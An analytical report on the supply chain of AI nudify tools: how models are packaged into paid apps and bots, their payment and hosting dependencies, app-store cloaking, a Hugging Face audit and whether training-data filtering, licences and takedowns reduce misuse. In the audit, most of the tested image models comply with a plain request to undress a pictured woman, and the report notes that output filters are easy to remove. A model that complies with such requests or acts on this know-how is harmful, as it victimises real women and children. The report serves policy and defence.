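Editing from one photograph was possible in 2022 with inpainting, in which Stable Diffusion redraws a selected part of a picture to match its surroundings. Later models made the results more convincing and added movement. Users may still need an adapter for sexual content that the base model does not produce well, but the same adapter works for every target. A personal adapter is still useful for a good likeness from many angles, since a model working from a single photograph has to invent the side of the face it does not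 show. Most people other than celebrities do not have enough pictures to train one.

In the 4chan data, SDXL, the Stable Diffusion model with the most adapters shared on the board, produced 36.4% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of other people. Of the 1,451 explicit models that users linked to, 864 were adapters for particular people, nearly all of them famous women. Videos were more likely than images to depict people who were not celebrities (60.3% compared with 53.5%). That gap is modest, given that the classifier sorting celebrities from other people was wrong on 12 of 100 test images. The twofold difference for SDXL is more convincing, because random sorting errors would tend to make the two groups look more alike.

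Cui and colleagues could not identify which model produced images in which someone had only removed the clothing from a real photograph. Their detector often classified these images as real, since most of each image was. The shares attributed to each model therefore leave out these images, which depend most directly on a single photograph.

Requests on the board were also simple. A user typically posted an ordinary photograph and a line of text, and someone with the hardware and skill returned the result. One producer asked users for a single picture and a choice from three effects. Requests for non-celebrities outnumbered those for celebrities by nearly three to one. The most active producer made 780 items, about 3% of those the researchers identified.

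Hardware still limits who can make videos at home. Wan 2.1 needs about 24 GB of graphics memory, compared with 8 GB for SDXL, and most of the clips last only five to eight seconds. But a guide for general Wan users that circulated on the board explained how to cut the time for one clip from 50 minutes to 5 on consumer hardware.

A host can search for adapters named after real people and delete them. Single-photo editing doesn't require such an adapter, and the victim's photograph never has to leave the user's computer, so the host sees only a general-purpose model and perhaps an explicit adapter that names nobody.

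## How models are packaged into apps, bots and web services

People on the 4chan board who lacked the hardware or skill to make a fake relied on volunteers, and Cui and colleagues found that only 22.6% of requests received a response. A packaged service gives a result to anyone who pays, without requiring them to post the victim's photograph on a forum.

### What a packager needs from other companies

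Suppose a packager downloads a modified copy of Heron, an invented image model from Larkfield, and rents a server with a powerful graphics card. Customers send a photograph, and the server runs the model and returns a picture. The same server can sit behind a web page, a phone app or a bot (an automated account on a messaging service such as Telegram). *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes bots that people add to group chats where members already share abusive images.

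A server that costs $1 an hour and takes 10 seconds per picture can make 360 pictures an hour at about 0.3 cents each. But if customers order only four pictures an hour, each one costs 25 cents. A packager therefore needs a steady flow of customers more than a better model, and much of the business is finding them.

People who package models into apps, bots and web services buy or borrow most of what they need. Ding and colleagues mapped these dependencies using over a hundred sources, including an audit of 85 nudify websites by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 sites in more detail.

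| Outside service | What the packager gets | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting and content delivery | A site that loads quickly and stays online | Amazon and Cloudflare served 62 of 85 sites |
| Single sign-on | Accounts that customers can open with one click | Google's worked on 53 of 85 sites |
| Payment | Revenue | 17 of 20 sites took cryptocurrency, 8 PayPal and 7 credit cards |
| Affiliates | New customers, for a share of the revenue | 8 of 20 sites |
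| Another nudify service's API | A working model without having to run one | 5 of 20 sites sold access |
| Search engines, advertising and app stores | Customers who did not already know the service | Not counted in these two samples |

Any of these companies can refuse to serve a packager, although some are easier to replace than others. Content delivery, for example, is separate from running the model, so a site that loses its delivery provider may only have to find another. MrDeepFakes, by contrast, shut down in May 2025 after a provider it depended on ended its service and the site lost data.

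### Prices and payment on 20 websites

Gibson and colleagues found their sites through campaign groups and articles that ranked the "top" nudify tools. Four of the initial 24 had gone offline by July 2024, when the researchers recorded what the other 20 showed visitors. For ethical reasons, they uploaded no photographs, so the study describes what the sites advertised without testing what they delivered.

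Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Ten stated in their terms of service that users needed the consent of the person pictured, and seven of these also said so during normal use, but none checked whether users had it. Nine sites also offered to place the person in a sexual scene.

The 19 automated sites charged an average of $0.31 per picture at their cheapest paid level, with prices ranging from $0.06 to $1.00. The remaining site employed people to operate the software and charged $20. At the average automated price, one picture of every pupil in a class of 30 would cost about $9, so price does little to limit abuse.

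Eight sites offered a free nude picture but blurred it or covered it with a large watermark. Seven sold watermark removal at their highest subscription level. These sites use watermarks mainly to get users to pay, which is a further reason to doubt that labelling protects victims of sexual imagery.

Packagers paid affiliates 25% to 50% of the revenue from customers the affiliates brought in. Five sites also gave ordinary users two or three free pictures for each new customer they referred. A business can afford to give away half its revenue only if its other costs are low, which is consistent with the cost calculation for a busy server.

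Five of the 17 sites that took cryptocurrency accepted nothing else, and four offered discounts of 10% to 20% for using it. (The paper's discussion says 16 sites took cryptocurrency, not 17.) The discounts suggest these sites preferred payments that no card company or bank could block. But sites that also took PayPal or cards presumably did so because some customers would not bother with cryptocurrency. Losing those options would probably reduce their sales but not shut them down.

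The sample is small and more than two years old, and it leaves out bots and phone apps. Gibson and colleagues warn against treating their counts as rates for all nudify services. Some results seem to hold more widely. Google sign-on worked on 12 of the 20 sites in the sample (60%), close to the 62% in Indicator's larger audit.

Traffic is very uneven. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* counted almost 21 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The least popular site had 375 visits and the most popular had almost 4 million, nearly a fifth of the total. Closing one of the largest sites would therefore affect far more users than closing a dozen of the smallest, at least until those users moved to another site.

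### Freelancers and teachers

Some packagers do the work for customers themselves. Ding and Suresh cite a count of over 1,700 paid deepfake services, and ordinary freelance marketplaces now carry similar offers. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, a study of the freelance site Fiverr, found 593 offers of explicit AI work, including the training of custom adapters. About three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Based on details extracted by a language model, 82.8% of the offers included features that could be used for deepfakes. More than half of the sellers targeted people who sell content on OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with adult performers, so many of the pictures may show invented people or the customers themselves.

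Other people learn to use the models without a packaged service. University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026) describes a study of 282,154 posts on 4chan and 78,308 on Reddit. The researchers looked for "educators", users who answer newcomers' questions and point them to models and tutorials. They report that 56.3% of the educators helped less experienced users become more advanced. Skilled users favoured 4chan, while those with less technical knowledge were more active on Reddit. People could still learn this way if paid services were shut down, though it takes much more effort than uploading a photograph.

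### What counts as a nudify app?

Many phone apps that offer ordinary photo editing can also produce nudes, which makes them harder to classify than a website called an undressing service. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* describes a working paper in which researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps by hand. They could make non-consensual nudes with 109 (70%). Another 16 refused some attempts but not all. The apps were typically advertised as a way to make friends laugh.

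This matters for estimates of revenue. Ding and colleagues cite Indicator's estimate that nudify services earn over $36 million. The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group that investigates technology companies, has published much larger numbers:

| Source | Downloads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Report cited by Ding and colleagues, early 2026 | 705 million | $117 million |
| *Dangerous by Design* | 483 million | $122 million |
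| *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps*, October 2026 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The last total, from Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), covers 135 apps, which average about 41 million downloads and $29 million in revenue each. These must include some very popular general-purpose editors. The total revenue is 32 times the figure in Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, mostly because the two reports include different apps, not because revenue grew that much in a few months. Neither total measures how much people spent on making nudes.

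Test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could download dozens of the apps in the October investigation, with or without parental controls. In the earlier investigation, the stores had rated 31 apps as suitable for minors.

### Ordinary apps with a hidden interface

Priyadarshini (2026) reported on 2 November 2026, in *A hidden network of nudifying tools was found lurking inside harmless looking*, that hundreds of apps posing as pet-photo editors, language tutors and similar tools contained explicit image generators. The findings came from *Advertised by Design*, a report by Paul Bouchaud of the European non-profit AI Forensics, and the magazine WIRED also covered the report.

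Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026) reports that the apps, once installed, sent a server the user's language, a unique identifier and information about where the user had come from. The server replied with an instruction to show either an innocent version of the app or an explicit one. People who had tapped one of the network's Facebook or Instagram advertisements could get a page of sexual templates to which they could add someone's photograph. People who installed the same app directly from the store would see an editor for hairstyles or pets.

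Apple gave a slightly different explanation, according to *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026). The company said the apps had followed its rules during review and that the developers changed the web content afterwards. Both accounts may be true, but they call for different checks. A second review would catch an app that had changed for everyone, but it would miss one that shows the explicit page only to people who arrive from an advertisement, unless the reviewer arrived the same way.

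AI Forensics traced 444 app records in the network through the settings of related websites. On 11 September 2026, 27 of the apps were on Google Play and 21 were in Apple's store, so the 444 were not all available at once, although some headlines implied they were. Apple removed 19 after receiving the relevant web addresses, and Google had removed most of the apps on its store before WIRED asked about them. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the investigators traced the network to a company in Hong Kong.

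AI Forensics also matched more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms to the network, all from 2026. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found far fewer, though it covered nudify services in general. Indicator's figure is a minimum, while AI Forensics searched for features such as repeated wording, a method that can find many more advertisements but may also pick up some unrelated ones. The true number is probably well above 11,000, but the evidence doesn't establish how far above.

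At least 5,909 of the advertisements in Indicator's sample promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta told WIRED that it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the hidden network and blocked 209 apps from advertising. Meta's own sales channels are part of the problem. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found a network of nudify advertisers working through one of Meta's main advertising partners in China, and accounts in that network continued to advertise.

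### The audit of free demos on Hugging Face

Some services need almost no packaging. Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", small web pages where anyone can try a model for free, and supplies the computing power for many of them. A developer can publish a model and a working demonstration in the same place. Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent, and in July 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin published an audit of how well the Spaces prevented such content.

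On 25 June they first collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories, then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to review the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% contained code to check the output for explicit material, and none checked the user's text or photograph.

The review covered only safeguards in each Space's own code. It would miss a filter run by an outside service that a Space calls, or a model that refuses sexual requests. Some popular Spaces may also do tasks that don't need a nudity filter. The audit gives neither the number of Spaces reviewed nor the language model's error rate, so the 3% is best read as evidence that such checks are rare.

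The researchers then tested whether the models themselves would refuse. They chose nine that powered the most prominent image-editing Spaces and gave each the same AI-generated picture of a person with one plain request to undress her. Seven complied. Nine models are too few to estimate a general compliance rate, but the test shows that a plain request was enough for most of these popular models. Stan (2026) writes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that ChatGPT and Gemini refuse this kind of request. The audit didn't test either one, though, and Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED investigation in which people had used both to change women's clothing in images to bikinis.

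For the third part, the researchers put up image-editing Spaces of their own and recorded what people asked for. The pages produced no pictures and returned an error message to everyone. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Another model, Google's Gemma 4, sorted them:

| Type of request | Share reported | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
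| To undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Depicting a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Requests to undress or sexualise someone therefore made up about 61% of the total, and 95% of these requests targeted women. Some of the people in the pictures may have been AI-generated, but the researchers could not tell how many.

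The 73% is not necessarily a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. People whose requests ChatGPT had refused might try every new editor they could find, while someone who wanted to remove a background would have little reason to choose an unknown one.

The error message could also have inflated the share. Suppose people with ordinary requests gave up after one attempt, while people seeking nudes tried three different wordings. The researchers removed duplicates but, to protect privacy, did not record who sent each request, so all three wordings would count. In that case 73% of the requests would have come from only 47% of the users:

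(0.73 ÷ 3) ÷ (0.73 ÷ 3 + 0.27) ≈ 0.47

Even then, nearly half of the visitors would have wanted sexual images.

Errors in the automatic sorting matter most for the smallest category. The researchers checked some of Gemma's decisions by hand but did not report how often it was wrong. If it mistook just 2% of the sexual requests about adults for requests about minors, that would add about 15 cases, more than a quarter of the 53. It could also have mistaken requests about minors for requests about adults. Judging age from a photograph is difficult, so the 6.7% figure is much less certain than the 73%.

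Unlike a download, a Space remains under the host's control. A 5 August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual nudes. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could produce them. The host could run such a test itself before making a demo public.

### Identifying the model inside a service

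Researchers can usually identify which model a public demo uses by reading its code. Commercial services keep their code private, and none of these studies measured how often an outsider can identify which models these services use.

Gibson and colleagues report that many of their 20 sites mentioned being built on open-source models, but they neither count these sites nor verify the claims. Ding and Suresh take their count of nudify programs from earlier sources and connect the programs to open face-swap projects, including DeepFaceLab. That connection can't hold for all of the programs in the same way, because DeepFaceLab needs many pictures of each target. A website that undresses someone from a single photograph almost certainly runs something else.

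It is often hard to tell from the finished pictures whether a generative model made them, because nudify sites specialise in editing photographs to make people look undressed, and the detector in the 4chan study often classified such images as real.

Resale makes it even harder to identify the model behind an app. If five sites let others use their models through an API, a dozen brands might share one model, and the people running a brand might not know which model it is. AI Forensics used website settings to connect apps to one another, but apps with the same operator don't necessarily use the same base model. A packager can also send requests to a closed model through its developer's API, so a nudify site doesn't prove that anyone published the weights of the model it uses.

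An investigator would usually need the server, the packager's records or a supplier's cooperation to prove that a commercial service uses a particular released model. Researchers without legal powers can show that downloadable models can do this work and that packagers say they use them, but they can seldom tell whether a given site runs Stable Diffusion, Flux or a model that was never public.

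## Which release decisions changed later misuse

The model inside a commercial nudify service is usually hidden, but Civitai's base-model tags can be used to compare how often people turned different releases into sexual models and examine whether developers' decisions explain the differences. The best comparison is between versions of Stable Diffusion. Version 1 was trained on largely unfiltered web images, but Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.

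### Two ingredients in the training data

An image model can combine things that it has only seen separately. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may therefore be able to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) even if it never saw any. To prevent this, the developer has to remove either the pictures of children or the adult pornography from the training data, in addition to any CSAM.

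Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on data that included some illegal images. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that Stanford researchers found over 1,000 child sexual abuse images in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. The dataset's publisher, LAION, released a cleaned version in August 2024, but this could not change models already trained on the old one. According to a press report kept by the AI Incident Database, the researchers found that other versions of Stable Diffusion could also produce some explicit images but considered 1.5 the most problematic. A case study of the child-protection organisation Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024), says variants of version 1.5 were still the most popular way to make AI-generated child sexual abuse material in dark-web abuse communities two years after the model's release.

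Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, a month after version 1.5. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, on why an open model could not include both images of children and sexual images: "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW."

How much a filter removes depends on its threshold. A classifier gave each picture a probability of being unsafe, and the developers discarded those above the threshold, which was 0.1 for version 2.0 according to the model card on Hugging Face. A beach photograph with a score of 0.3 would have been discarded, although that score meant it was probably harmless. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number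 of people in the dataset". For version 2.1, released within weeks, the company continued the training with a threshold of 0.98, which would have let the beach photograph through. The label "2.x" on Civitai therefore covers both the version with the strict filter and the one with the much looser filter.

### 37,075 sexual variants and 186

Kamachee and colleagues counted the Civitai models made from each generation of Stable Diffusion, including the later version XL:

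| Version | Sexual content in the training data | Sexual variants | Ratio | Ordinary variants (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| XL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

The ratio divides the number of sexual variants by the number of ordinary ones, not by the total. Dividing each count by its ratio therefore gives the last column, which makes it possible to split the fall from version 1 to version 2 into two parts:

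37,075 ÷ 186 ≈ 199 (fall in sexual variants)

75,700 ÷ 930 ≈ 81 (fall in ordinary variants)

0.49 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.45 (fall in the ratio)

and 81 × 2.45 ≈ 199. Most of the 200-fold drop came from a general lack of interest in version 2. The mix of variants changed much less, with the sexual share of the total falling from about 33% to 17%.

The filter's effect depends on why people lost interest in version 2. Suppose version 2 would have attracted only 930 ordinary variants even without the filter. At version 1's ratio of sexual to ordinary variants, people would then have made about 456 sexual variants, so the filter prevented about 270. If the filter caused the whole loss of interest, it prevented nearly 36,900 sexual variants of version 2. The Civitai counts alone are compatible with either figure.

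A filtered model may still have many sexual variants if it becomes popular. If version 2 had attracted as many ordinary variants as version 1 and kept its own ratio of 0.20, it would have had about 15,000 sexual variants.

Kamachee and colleagues also searched Civitai's images for three explicit terms. They got at least 179,345 results for version 1, 128 for version 2 and at least 300,000 for XL. The drop from version 1 to version 2 was at least 1,400-fold, much larger than the fall for models. But they give no matching count of ordinary images, so it isn't clear how much of this drop also came from a general loss of interest.

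### Why users left version 2

People also had good reasons unrelated to sexual images to avoid version 2. Stability AI had replaced the text encoder, which turns a written prompt into numbers the image model can use. Mostaque said that OpenAI's encoder, used in version 1, recognized many celebrities and artists, while the new one did not. Fortune (2022) also attributes the loss of sexual images to the training data and the other losses to the new encoder. Prompts that people had learned to use for a particular artist's style no longer worked. Adapters made for version 1 did not work with version 2, so anyone who switched had to give up a growing library of them.

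The encoder may also have reduced misuse directly. A model that does not recognise an actress's name is less useful for making sexual images of her, even if it draws nudity well. Some of the fall in the ratio could therefore come from a change that Stability AI did not make for safety reasons.

Users did complain about the filter, though. One Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues wrote that version 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". Another called it poor for celebrities, artists and sexual content, which fits both explanations. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. The filter also caused some of the damage to ordinary uses, because its strict threshold removed so many pictures of people. Someone who wanted portraits for a fantasy novel therefore also had a reason to stay with version 1.5.

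Version 2.1 partly tests whether the strict filter was the main obstacle for ordinary users, since loosening it should then have brought many of them back. Stability AI reported better images of people and anatomy, but the two versions together still had fewer than 1,000 ordinary variants. This suggests that the encoder and the existing library for version 1.5 mattered a great deal, although first impressions may also have been hard to reverse.

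The filter probably discouraged sexual use, but the 200-fold difference greatly overstates the likely effect of filtering alone. It also does not measure harm prevented, because people who rejected version 2 could keep using version 1.5, and many sexual variants depict invented people.

### What was in XL's training data?

Version XL, released in July 2023, is weak evidence that filtering works, because Stability AI did not disclose whether it filtered the training data. Kamachee and colleagues suggest that the company went back to training on sexual images after the protests, and that sexual use then rose. Their main evidence that XL's data was unfiltered is the number of sexual variants, which they also use the training data to explain.

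In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead suspected that Stability AI had filtered XL's data as well, because XL produced the fewest unsafe images in their tests. They collected 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images, most of them sexual, and generated ten images per prompt with each version of Stable Diffusion. On average, a classifier marked 20.9% of the images from version 1.5 as unsafe, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from XL.

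If Stability AI did filter XL, then a filtered model can be popular and still have the highest proportion of sexual variants of the three, and version 2 probably failed for reasons other than filtering. If it did not, then the version with the lowest unsafe score when tested unmodified was also the one people later adapted for sexual content most often, relative to its ordinary use. Either way, Stability AI could not have predicted from XL's low unsafe score how people would modify it.

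### Wan and a controlled experiment

The video model Wan is a second reason to doubt that filtering alone is enough. In one sentence of its technical report for Wan 2.1, Alibaba says it scored all its training data for sexual content and filtered out inappropriate material. The report gives no threshold or error rate, and Alibaba did not answer questions from Kamachee and colleagues. Wan still became the model most often used to make the abusive videos on the 4chan board. The filter may have been weak, or people who modified the model may have trained the missing content back in. Wan was also the dominant model for ordinary videos on Civitai, so its filter did not drive users away the way version 2's may have.

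Creţu and colleagues avoided the problem of popularity by training their own models, so that only the filter differed. They used two collections of captioned pictures, one of about 2.3 million images and the other of 34.3 million. On each collection, they trained one model with all the pictures and another without the pictures of children that a detector found. Testing with CSAM would be illegal and unethical, so they used "a child wearing glasses" as a harmless substitute. Like CSAM, it combines two concepts, only one of which the filter removes.

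The first difficulty was finding every picture with a child in it. In a comparison of more than 20 detection methods, the best found 93.9% of the pictures with children but wrongly flagged 35% of those without. In a collection of 2 billion pictures, 7% of them with children, that method would miss about 8.5 million pictures of children.

They then estimated how many attempts a user would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

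1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

and they looked for the smallest *n* that brings this to 95%. With the filtered models and ordinary prompts, the answer was 12 attempts for the smaller collection and 9 for the larger. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 23% each. The filter did have some effect, as success was less frequent than with the unfiltered models and the children looked seven to eight years older on average. But a user who can generate a picture in seconds will hardly notice a dozen attempts.

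Brief fine-tuning removed most of the protection that remained from filtering. Users of the fine-tuned models needed one more attempt than with the unfiltered model in one case and no more in the other. Filtering also had no measurable effect on how well a model could learn a particular person's face, although that test involved only three people and five raters.

Even if a better detector removed every unwanted image from the training data, fine-tuning could still teach the model what was missing. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared after the model was trained. The model could not draw it from any description they tried. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, it produced Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

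Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters for images of children offer limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones. This fairly describes what a motivated person can do, but most people do not fine-tune models. Mostaque had told version 2's critics that they could add sexual content themselves, yet Civitai has only 186 such variants. Modifiers had little reason to make the effort while version 1.5 was available, though some probably would have without it. The glasses test may also make misuse look easier than it is, because glasses are a substitute for sexual imagery and do not cover the poses and bodies it involves.

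Broader filtering can give stronger protection against prompting, but the model loses more abilities. The developers of GLIDE, an earlier image model, removed all pictures of people from its training data and could not get it to draw anyone, so few illustrators would choose it. Even the narrower filter in the experiment made one model worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most of its playground pictures had contained children.

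### Output filters and licences

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with an output filter that checks each finished picture and blocks those it classifies as sexual. Like Roop's nudity check, the filter was easy to remove.

The filter's location was a bigger problem than its accuracy. Wu and colleagues compared several classifiers with human judgments and chose this filter to count unsafe images in their study. It could have blocked many sexual pictures before users saw them if it had run on a developer's server, but users who run it on their own computers can turn it off.

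Some users want the safety filter. For example, a company that builds a greeting-card app on Stable Diffusion may want to keep nudity off its cards. The filter's quality and documentation matter to such companies, but Rando, Paleka and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that it was poorly documented and ignored violence. A well-documented filter can prevent accidents in legitimate apps, but it will do little to stop packagers who are selling nudity.

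Licences also depend on users' cooperation, because a developer that cannot see what people generate on their own computers cannot tell who is breaking the terms. In material that the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) published, Stability AI pointed out that its licence prohibits unlawful, exploitative or misleading use, but added that the user "ultimately determines the content and usage" of what the model generates.

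Developers can at least ask people for contact details before a download. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) notes that this may record who obtained the model but cannot control what they do with it. If the first recipient uploads a variant elsewhere, the record does not cover the people who download that variant, and the developer's terms seldom carry over to applications that use the model.

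Among the ten families of video models that Kamachee and colleagues compared, licence clauses mentioning non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) showed no sign of reducing sexual use. Five of the families have such a clause. On the Reddit measure of how far a family's use leans towards sexual content, the median is 0.46 for those five and 0.05 for the others. For models on Civitai and its archive, the order reverses, with medians of 0.77 with the clause and 0.85 without. Ten families are too few for a firm conclusion.

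A licence may affect a developer's legal liability more than it affects what users do. A 2025 Arkansas law lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". Given this record, a developer would struggle to defend a licence clause as its only safeguard.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Since fine-tuning can restore what a filter removed, some researchers are trying to make fine-tuning harder. Older "unlearning" methods alter a finished model so that it no longer produces an unwanted subject, but the model can often relearn it quickly. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen et al., 2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to compare one such method with two that aim for lasting resistance to relearning.

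GIFT, a method from Abdalla and colleagues, alternates between two kinds of training. One keeps the model good at making ordinary pictures. The other makes it worse at depicting the unwanted subject and scrambles its internal signals for that subject, so that later training has less to build on. They tested GIFT on 26 objects, ten artists' styles and explicit images.

The model treated with the older unlearning method recovered Vincent van Gogh's style within 100 training steps. IMMA, a competing resistance method, blocked the style throughout but damaged the model's ability to learn harmless subjects. GIFT blocked it for about 600 steps, after which the model began to copy the paintings in the new training set but still could not apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. With explicit images, the model treated with GIFT kept producing noisy or failed pictures in tests of up to 2,500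 steps, but it could still learn harmless subjects.

This is promising, but the test was small. The researchers used 40 explicit pictures, half for the defence and half for the attack. Someone modifying a model could use many more pictures and train for longer. Each model resisted only one concept. Abdalla and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee full protection and that future techniques might get around it.

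As with Roop's filter, one person who defeats this kind of defence can share the result. Defeating it therefore has to take too many resources even for the most capable person willing to share. Slowing that person down could still be worthwhile, particularly if a better-protected model replaces the old one in the meantime.

Protecting individual victims in this way would also be difficult, because a developer can collect explicit images in advance but not photographs of every potential victim. Resistance to explicit content is the more practical goal, because it would apply whoever was in the photograph. None of the ten video developers reported using any such method, so there is no evidence yet of how it affects misuse after a real release.

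### What ten video developers disclosed

Kamachee and colleagues searched the ten developers' technical reports and licences for safeguards against sexual misuse. They also wrote to all ten and received one brief reply, from the developers of CogVideoX.

| Model | Filtering of sexual training data | Tests for sexual content | NCII in the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | One sentence | No mention | No mention |
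| Stable Video Diffusion | No mention | No mention | Two sections |
| HunyuanVideo | No mention | No mention | One bullet point |
| LTX-Video | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| SeedVR2 | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| CogVideoX | By email, without details | By email, without details | No mention |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | No mention | No mention | Two bullet points |
| Stable Virtual Camera | No mention | No mention | Two sections |
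| Cosmos | No mention | At least a paragraph | One sentence |
| Mochi 1 | No mention | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten developers mentioned staged deployment, training against harmful fine-tuning or tests of what the model could do after fine-tuning. Some may have done more than they published, and Kamachee and colleagues read only English documents although several developers are based outside English-speaking countries. But outsiders can't assess safeguards that developers don't disclose. The most common disclosure was a licence clause, which takes the least effort of any measure in the table and is among the hardest to enforce.

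The missing fine-tuning tests matter most, because modifiers rarely leave an open-weight model as they found it. Creţu and colleagues offer a simple way to express what such a test should measure. The time a person needs to get an unwanted picture is roughly

*t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q*

where *t*₁ is the time to modify the model, *t*₂ the time to generate and check one picture, and *Q* the number of attempts needed for a high chance of success.

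If Larkfield's Heron takes an hour to modify and ten seconds per picture, a safeguard that raises *Q* from 3 to 12 adds 90 seconds to a total of just over an hour. For an open-weight model, Larkfield would do better to raise the modification time, *t*₁, ideally until modifying Heron takes about as much work as training a new model. A test that only sends prompts to the original Heron would not measure *t*₁. Since one person can modify Heron and share the result, *t*₁ for everyone else may be only the time it takes to download a file.

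The law explains part of the gap, because testing whether a model can produce CSAM may itself create illegal images. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorise approved organisations to run such tests, but Mai and colleagues report that this exemption is not yet operational, and the United States has none. Developers can still use substitutes, as Creţu and colleagues did, or test with pictures of invented adults, as AI Forensics did with image-editing models, so legal risk is a weak reason for running no fine-tuning tests at all.

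### A trial before the weights are public

A trial period lets a developer see how people use a model while the developer can still change it. Kamachee and colleagues suggest running it as a beta test, where people send prompts to the developer's server, or as a hosted fine-tuning service, where they can also train their own variants on that server. The fine-tuning service gives the developer a much better idea of what people who modify the model will do with the weights.

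Larkfield could offer such a service for Heron as a three-month trial. It might find that some customers upload photographs of one woman together with explicit pictures. It could refuse these jobs and close the accounts, but the same people could do the work at home once the weights were public. The trial would reduce later misuse only if Larkfield used what it learned to change the training data, make Heron harder to fine-tune or keep the weights private. The first two remedies are imperfect, so a developer that starts a trial needs to be willing to consider keeping the weights private.

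Stable Diffusion's weights leaked during a research stage that lasted 12 days, so the case is better evidence about a hurried release than about trials in general. ByteDance imposed a more serious restriction by withholding its voice encoder, but an unofficial replacement was circulating within about four months.

None of these image and video releases is a documented case of a developer running a trial, finding sexual misuse, changing the model and then publishing the weights. The argument for trials rests on what developers could learn from them, and nobody has yet measured how much misuse trials would prevent.

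## What removal after release achieves

Developers and hosts can take down a program or model after its release, as Microsoft did with VibeVoice. Removal doesn't affect saved copies, but it makes the program or model harder for new users to find and run.

Suppose a host deletes the page for Heron, Larkfield's image model, three months after its release. The page drops out of search results, links in old tutorials stop working, and so do programs that fetch Heron automatically. Nobody fixes bugs or answers questions there any more. Skilled users will hardly notice, but newcomers have to find a copy, decide whether a stranger's upload is safe to run, and get it working without much help. The effect of deletion therefore depends largely on how soon someone puts up a replacement page that newcomers can use.

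| What disappeared | Who acted | What appeared afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepNude, June 2019 | Its makers | Open code on GitHub by early July |
| Copies of DeepNude, by 9 July 2019 | GitHub | Copies on other sites |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024 | Runway | Copies on Hugging Face |
| MrDeepFakes, May 2025 | A service provider | More activity on other forums |
| Civitai's models of real people, May 2025 | Civitai | Over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face by July |

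### DeepNude

DeepNude turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its makers withdrew it in June 2019 after the technology site Motherboard reported on it. According to Cisco, it had been on the market for four days. The makers said that the probability of misuse was "too high" and that some copies would surely spread (Thalen, *GitHub bans copies of ‘DeepNude’ app that undresses women in photos*).

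People who had downloaded DeepNude made their own versions and put the code on GitHub. The app's makers may have contributed, since MobyGeek's *GitHub Bans Copies Of DeepNude, The App Used To Undresses Women* reports that they uploaded the core algorithm. By 9 July GitHub had removed the code, citing its rules on sexual content, but copies continued to spread elsewhere.

Nobody counted DeepNude's users before and after its makers withdrew it or GitHub deleted the open code. The withdrawal may have widened access, because the full version had cost $50 and stamped "FAKE" on its pictures, while the open code was free and anyone could change it. GitHub's deletion at least took the code off the site where programmers were most likely to look for it.

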